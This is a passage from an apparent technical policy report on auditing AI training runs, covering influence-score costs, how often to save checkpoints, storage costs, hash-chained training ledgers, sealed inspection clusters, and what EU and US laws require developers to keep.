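To compute an influence score, the verifier needs a gradient for each document, which takes about as much compute as training on it. Scoring all the declared data at one checkpoint therefore takes about as much compute as the original run. Scoring the data of one segment takes about as much as retraining that segment, and retraining gives a more reliable answer.

Li and colleagues needed 186 hours on two H200 graphics processors to process 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens with a 70-billion-weight model. At that rate, the minimum costs would be:

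| Documents scored at one checkpoint | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| All declared data, ten trillion tokens | 1.9 million |
| One segment of 10 billion tokens | 1,900 |
| The 20,000 biology papers, 200 million tokens | 38 |

At TrackStar's rate, an index for ten trillion tokens would take about 5.4 petabytes of storage, and the TracIn formula needs gradients at several checkpoints. A verifier would do better to search for candidate passages by keyword or meaning first, then compute influence scores only for those.

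## Which checkpoints to save, how long to keep them and who may inspect them

Every test described so far relies on records that the developer makes during training. If the developer didn't save a checkpoint, the verifier can recover it only by repeating the run up to that point, and hardware noise would make even that copy inexact. A regulator therefore has to set its record-keeping rules before training starts.

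### How far apart the checkpoints can be

The data-order test needs the fewest checkpoints, since Choi and colleagues require only two per epoch. A ten-trillion-token run that goes through its data once would meet this requirement with one checkpoint halfway through and another at the end.

The subtraction bound also works when checkpoints are fairly far apart. For the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, it was still only about 0.05 for honest training with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, five times Pythia's usual interval.

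Finding hidden additions requires checkpoints saved closer together. The table applies three spacings to a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training run. It assumes that the developer hid extra text equal to one thirty-second of the text used in 1,000 training steps. One thirty-second is the smallest share of a segment that retraining has detected.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Compute to retrain one segment | Hidden text as a share of its segment |
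|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 143 | 0.7% of the run | 3.1% |
| 5,000 | 29 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 71,500 | 2 | 50% | 0.04% |

With 10% of the run's compute, the verifier could retrain 14 segments at the first spacing but only two at the second. Saving checkpoints close together matters less if the developer also keeps a record of every step, as in *Training Witnesses*.

The developer should also save a checkpoint whenever it changes the data mixture or starts a new stage of training. Otherwise one segment would include training from before and after the change, and the verifier would struggle to tell a legitimate jump in hazard scores from a suspicious one.

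### What to save with the weights

The weights alone are enough for the memorization tests, the weight-change screen and the capability curves. To retrain a segment, the verifier also needs:

- the optimizer state;
- the random state, meaning the seeds and the current position of every random-number generator that training uses;
- the data for the segment, in order;
- the training code and settings, including the learning-rate schedule;
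- the software versions and the type of chip.

The developer should also keep the documents its filter removed, under tight security.

Checkpoints should have the same numerical precision as the training run. Developers often round weights to two bytes each to save space, which in bfloat16 typically shifts a weight by 0.1% to 0.2%. If the weights move by only 1% of their size during a late segment, rounding alone would add roughly 0.15 to the reproduction error, which could hide the mismatch caused by a small addition to the training data.

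Some of these records are easy to lose. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a Tamil language model on a rented machine. A program copied the checkpoints elsewhere during the run, but the step-by-step measurements and logs from the main stage of training existed only on that machine. The developers checked the hashes of the data files throughout the run, and the hashes always matched.

### What storage takes

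A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take 12 terabytes, if each weight and its two optimizer values were stored at 4 bytes apiece. Saving 143 of these checkpoints would take 1.7 petabytes. The training text would add little, since ten trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take 40 terabytes, a little more than three checkpoints.

Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte solid-state drive. At that price, the drives for 1.7 petabytes would cost about $77,000, before backups, servers and security.

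For comparison, training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a trillion-weight model on ten trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. Even if every chip ran at the full speed they assume, the training would cost about $17 million, so one set of drives would add less than 0.5% to that. Many trillion-weight models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes training cheaper and storage a larger share of the cost.

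A developer could halve the storage, to about 800 terabytes, by saving the weights every 1,000 steps but the optimizer state only every 5,000. The verifier would have to start each re-run at one of the 29 full checkpoints, but it could compare its weights with the developer's every 1,000 steps and trace the first mismatch to a stretch of that length. However, hardware noise would build up over the longer re-run.

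### How long to keep the records

*SciCheck* proposes that the developer combine the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints into a single hash, submit it, and then keep only the segments that the verifier draws for checking. Storage never exceeds one epoch's worth of checkpoints. In pretraining, one epoch may be the whole run, in which case this saves storage only if the verifier draws segments after shorter stretches.

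Deleting the other checkpoints rules out later tests. If the verifier learns of another 500 hazardous papers a year after a model's release, it needs checkpoints from throughout the run to compute the papers' memorization deltas. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing programs securely until analysis methods improve. A developer considering a false claim would then have to worry about future tests as well as current ones.

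These are good reasons to keep the full transcript for as long as anyone uses the model. The same applies while developers use models trained on its output, because a verifier may need to check where those models' synthetic data came from.

If a developer trains on customers' conversations, storing them for a long time raises the risk of leaks and may conflict with privacy law. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data such as usage logs for perhaps a few days if no discrepancies turn up. They also suggest that the verifier pick a random sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the text, and that the developer store only that sample. A sample would not be enough to retrain a segment, so the verifier would have to choose its segments before the developer deleted the rest of the data.

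### Records the developer cannot rewrite

A developer that holds all its own records could alter them before an audit. To make this detectable, it can chain the records together with hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes such a ledger. The developer computes a commitment C₀ to the starting weights, which works like a hash of them. After each step or checkpoint, it writes an entry with the step number, the documents in the batch, the validation results and a commitment to the new weights. The chain is

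h₀ = C₀, and then hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

where ‖ means joining end to end. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An auditor recomputes the chain, checks that the document list matches a commitment made at the start, compares the first and last weights with the claimed ones, and checks that the recorded results are consistent.

A developer could still change an entry in the chain and recompute everything after it, so the developer has to send each new hash to an outside party during training. The hashes of 143 checkpoints come to less than 5 kilobytes and don't reveal the weights. They prove only that the developer hasn't changed the records since sending the hashes, so the verifier still has to use retraining to check whether the records were true to begin with.

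Under Shavit's proposal, chip firmware would save snapshots of the weights, which could provide a second record. In large runs, each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard, so the transcript also has to show how the developer divided the weights among chips. Shavit recommends taking snapshots as rarely as possible while ensuring that any chip used in a large run holds one.

The inspector also has to know that the chip ran the logging firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips able to sign records securely would take one to three years to design and deploy, assuming political will like that in the United States after the 9/11 attacks. Many chips can already sign data in some form, but it is unclear whether they can withstand a determined attacker.

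These records cover only runs that the developer declares. Finding undeclared runs takes other methods, such as monitoring the chips' power use and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used this kind of monitoring to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

### Reinforcement learning

The certified seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scored answers for the next update. Choi and colleagues' protocol also excludes methods that train several models together.

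The version of the seed for data that arrives in batches is a partial substitute, with each round of scored answers treated as one batch. This would fix the order of the answers, but the developer would still control how the model produced them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that helps it forge a transcript, but they don't give a full procedure.

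A verifier could load a checkpoint, rerun a sample of the recorded prompts with the recorded random seeds and batches, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to getting identical output from a model twice, including random sampling, rounding, and designs in which other requests in the same batch affect the answer. They conclude that relatively simple methods can remove all six.

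This works directly only for answers the model wrote at a saved checkpoint, because the model's weights change with every update. To check a later answer, the verifier would have to replay the updates between the checkpoint and that answer.

The transcript for this stage would have to include the prompts, answers, scores, random seeds and batches. It would also have to include any text the model fetched from websites or other tools, since a web page may change before the audit. If the grader is a model, the verifier needs its training transcript too, because a grader trained on the excluded biology could pass some of it on through its scores. Storing the text is easy, since a trillion tokens of answers would take 4 terabytes, a third of the size of one checkpoint.

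Replaying single updates could also help. According to *Training Witnesses*, its method works for any update that can run as a self-contained program, which should include the updates in reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it only on language-model pretraining. Replaying an update also would not show that the recorded answers came from the model.

### Fine-tuning and later versions

The transcript has to run up to the released weights, so the developer needs to save the data and the starting and final weights of every later stage, and deposit a hash of each version it releases. Developers may update a model many times after launch, and each update would extend the transcript.

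When fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model, known as a LoRA adapter, the developer can save the original weights once and save only the adapter for each version. For such fine-tuning, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes cryptographic systems that prove each step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

*ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning that a customer outsources to another company, cites one proof system whose creators measured proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per training step. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step fine-tune would take 34 to 69 hours. *ReplayAudit* instead relies on sealed records and replays only selected parts of the training.

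### Inspecting without copying the model

A full transcript contains everything a thief would need to use the model and continue training it. The trillion-weight model's final weights take up 4 terabytes and would fit on two of the $90 drives. Developers will therefore be reluctant to send transcripts to an auditor's office.

Shavit's proposed sealed cluster would avoid this, because the verifier runs its tests there and the cluster returns only the results. Baker and colleagues propose limiting results to a few bits, such as pass or fail, so that little else can leak out. As an alternative to a separate cluster, they also list chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that shields data even from the machine's operator.

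A sealed cluster has to be large. Suppose the developer trained on 100,000 chips for 100 days and saved 143 checkpoints. Retraining one segment would take 70,000 chip-days, or 70 days on a sealed cluster of 1,000 similar chips. With 2,000 checkpoints, a segment would take five days, but the checkpoints would fill 24 petabytes. Verifiers will probably have to inspect large runs partly on the developer's own machines, or build much larger clusters.

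Cryptography might eventually let the verifier run some tests without seeing the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint and proves its loss on a known set of texts. The verifier learns that value and nothing else about the weights or training data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

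In principle, a verifier could use this to compute memorization scores by asking for the proven loss on the biology papers, and on similar unseen papers, at every checkpoint. The developer would learn which papers the verifier was checking, but only after committing to its checkpoints. Nobody appears to have tried this on a series of pretraining checkpoints, and it would not replace retraining.

### Who gets to look, and when

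Several auditors can independently review the same transcript, and Choi and colleagues hope this will build trust between competing companies and countries. They also warn that governments could use these tools to enforce harmful restrictions, and that compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones.

Baker and colleagues suggest widening access in stages when the evidence is unclear. The verifier first asks for an explanation, then samples the suspicious part of the run more heavily. If doubts remain, it can have the tests reveal more than usual. People may then read the developer's records directly, starting with the employees who worked most closely on the run. Letting outside inspectors read the code comes late because it gives up confidentiality. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off its clusters during the investigation, at a high economic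 cost.

Escalating in stages suits checkpoint audits because hardware noise may cause a single re-run to fail. It also gives honest developers a reason to keep good records, since gaps could lead to more intrusive checks.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on, among other things, the training process and the type, origin and filtering of the training data. The Act's list of required documentation doesn't include checkpoints. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission can request the documentation and evaluate a model itself, with access that may include source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories keep their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

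California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The state's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. If they black out parts of the published documents, they must keep the full versions for five years. Neither law requires developers to save checkpoints or give outside auditors access to training data.

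New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The state later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law. Even the original requirement covered tests of the model, not the training run.

The EU and California laws do not appear to stop a developer from deleting its intermediate checkpoints as soon as it releases a model. If it did, anyone who later requested access would get documents and the finished model, but not the intermediate checkpoints that most of these tests need.

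### Who publishes checkpoints

A few developers publish intermediate checkpoints voluntarily. They are mostly nonprofit or academic groups:

- EleutherAI, for Pythia and most of the *Deep Ignorance* models;
- the Allen Institute for AI, for its OLMo models;
- LLM360, an open research project that released 360 checkpoints of its 7-billion-weight model Amber in 2023.

An auditor could use these checkpoints to practise an audit on a run whose data is known.

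Published checkpoints are often in a format meant for running the model, which may leave out the optimizer state. *Agaram 2.5B* describes converting its checkpoints to such a format and confirming that one converted model gave nearly the same next-token scores as the original. That match is close enough for measuring loss, but an auditor who wants to retrain a segment should ask for the original files.

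The leading commercial developers don't appear to publish intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight models, but it released only the finished models. Outsiders can query those models and train them further, but they cannot retrain a segment of the training run or compute a memorization delta.
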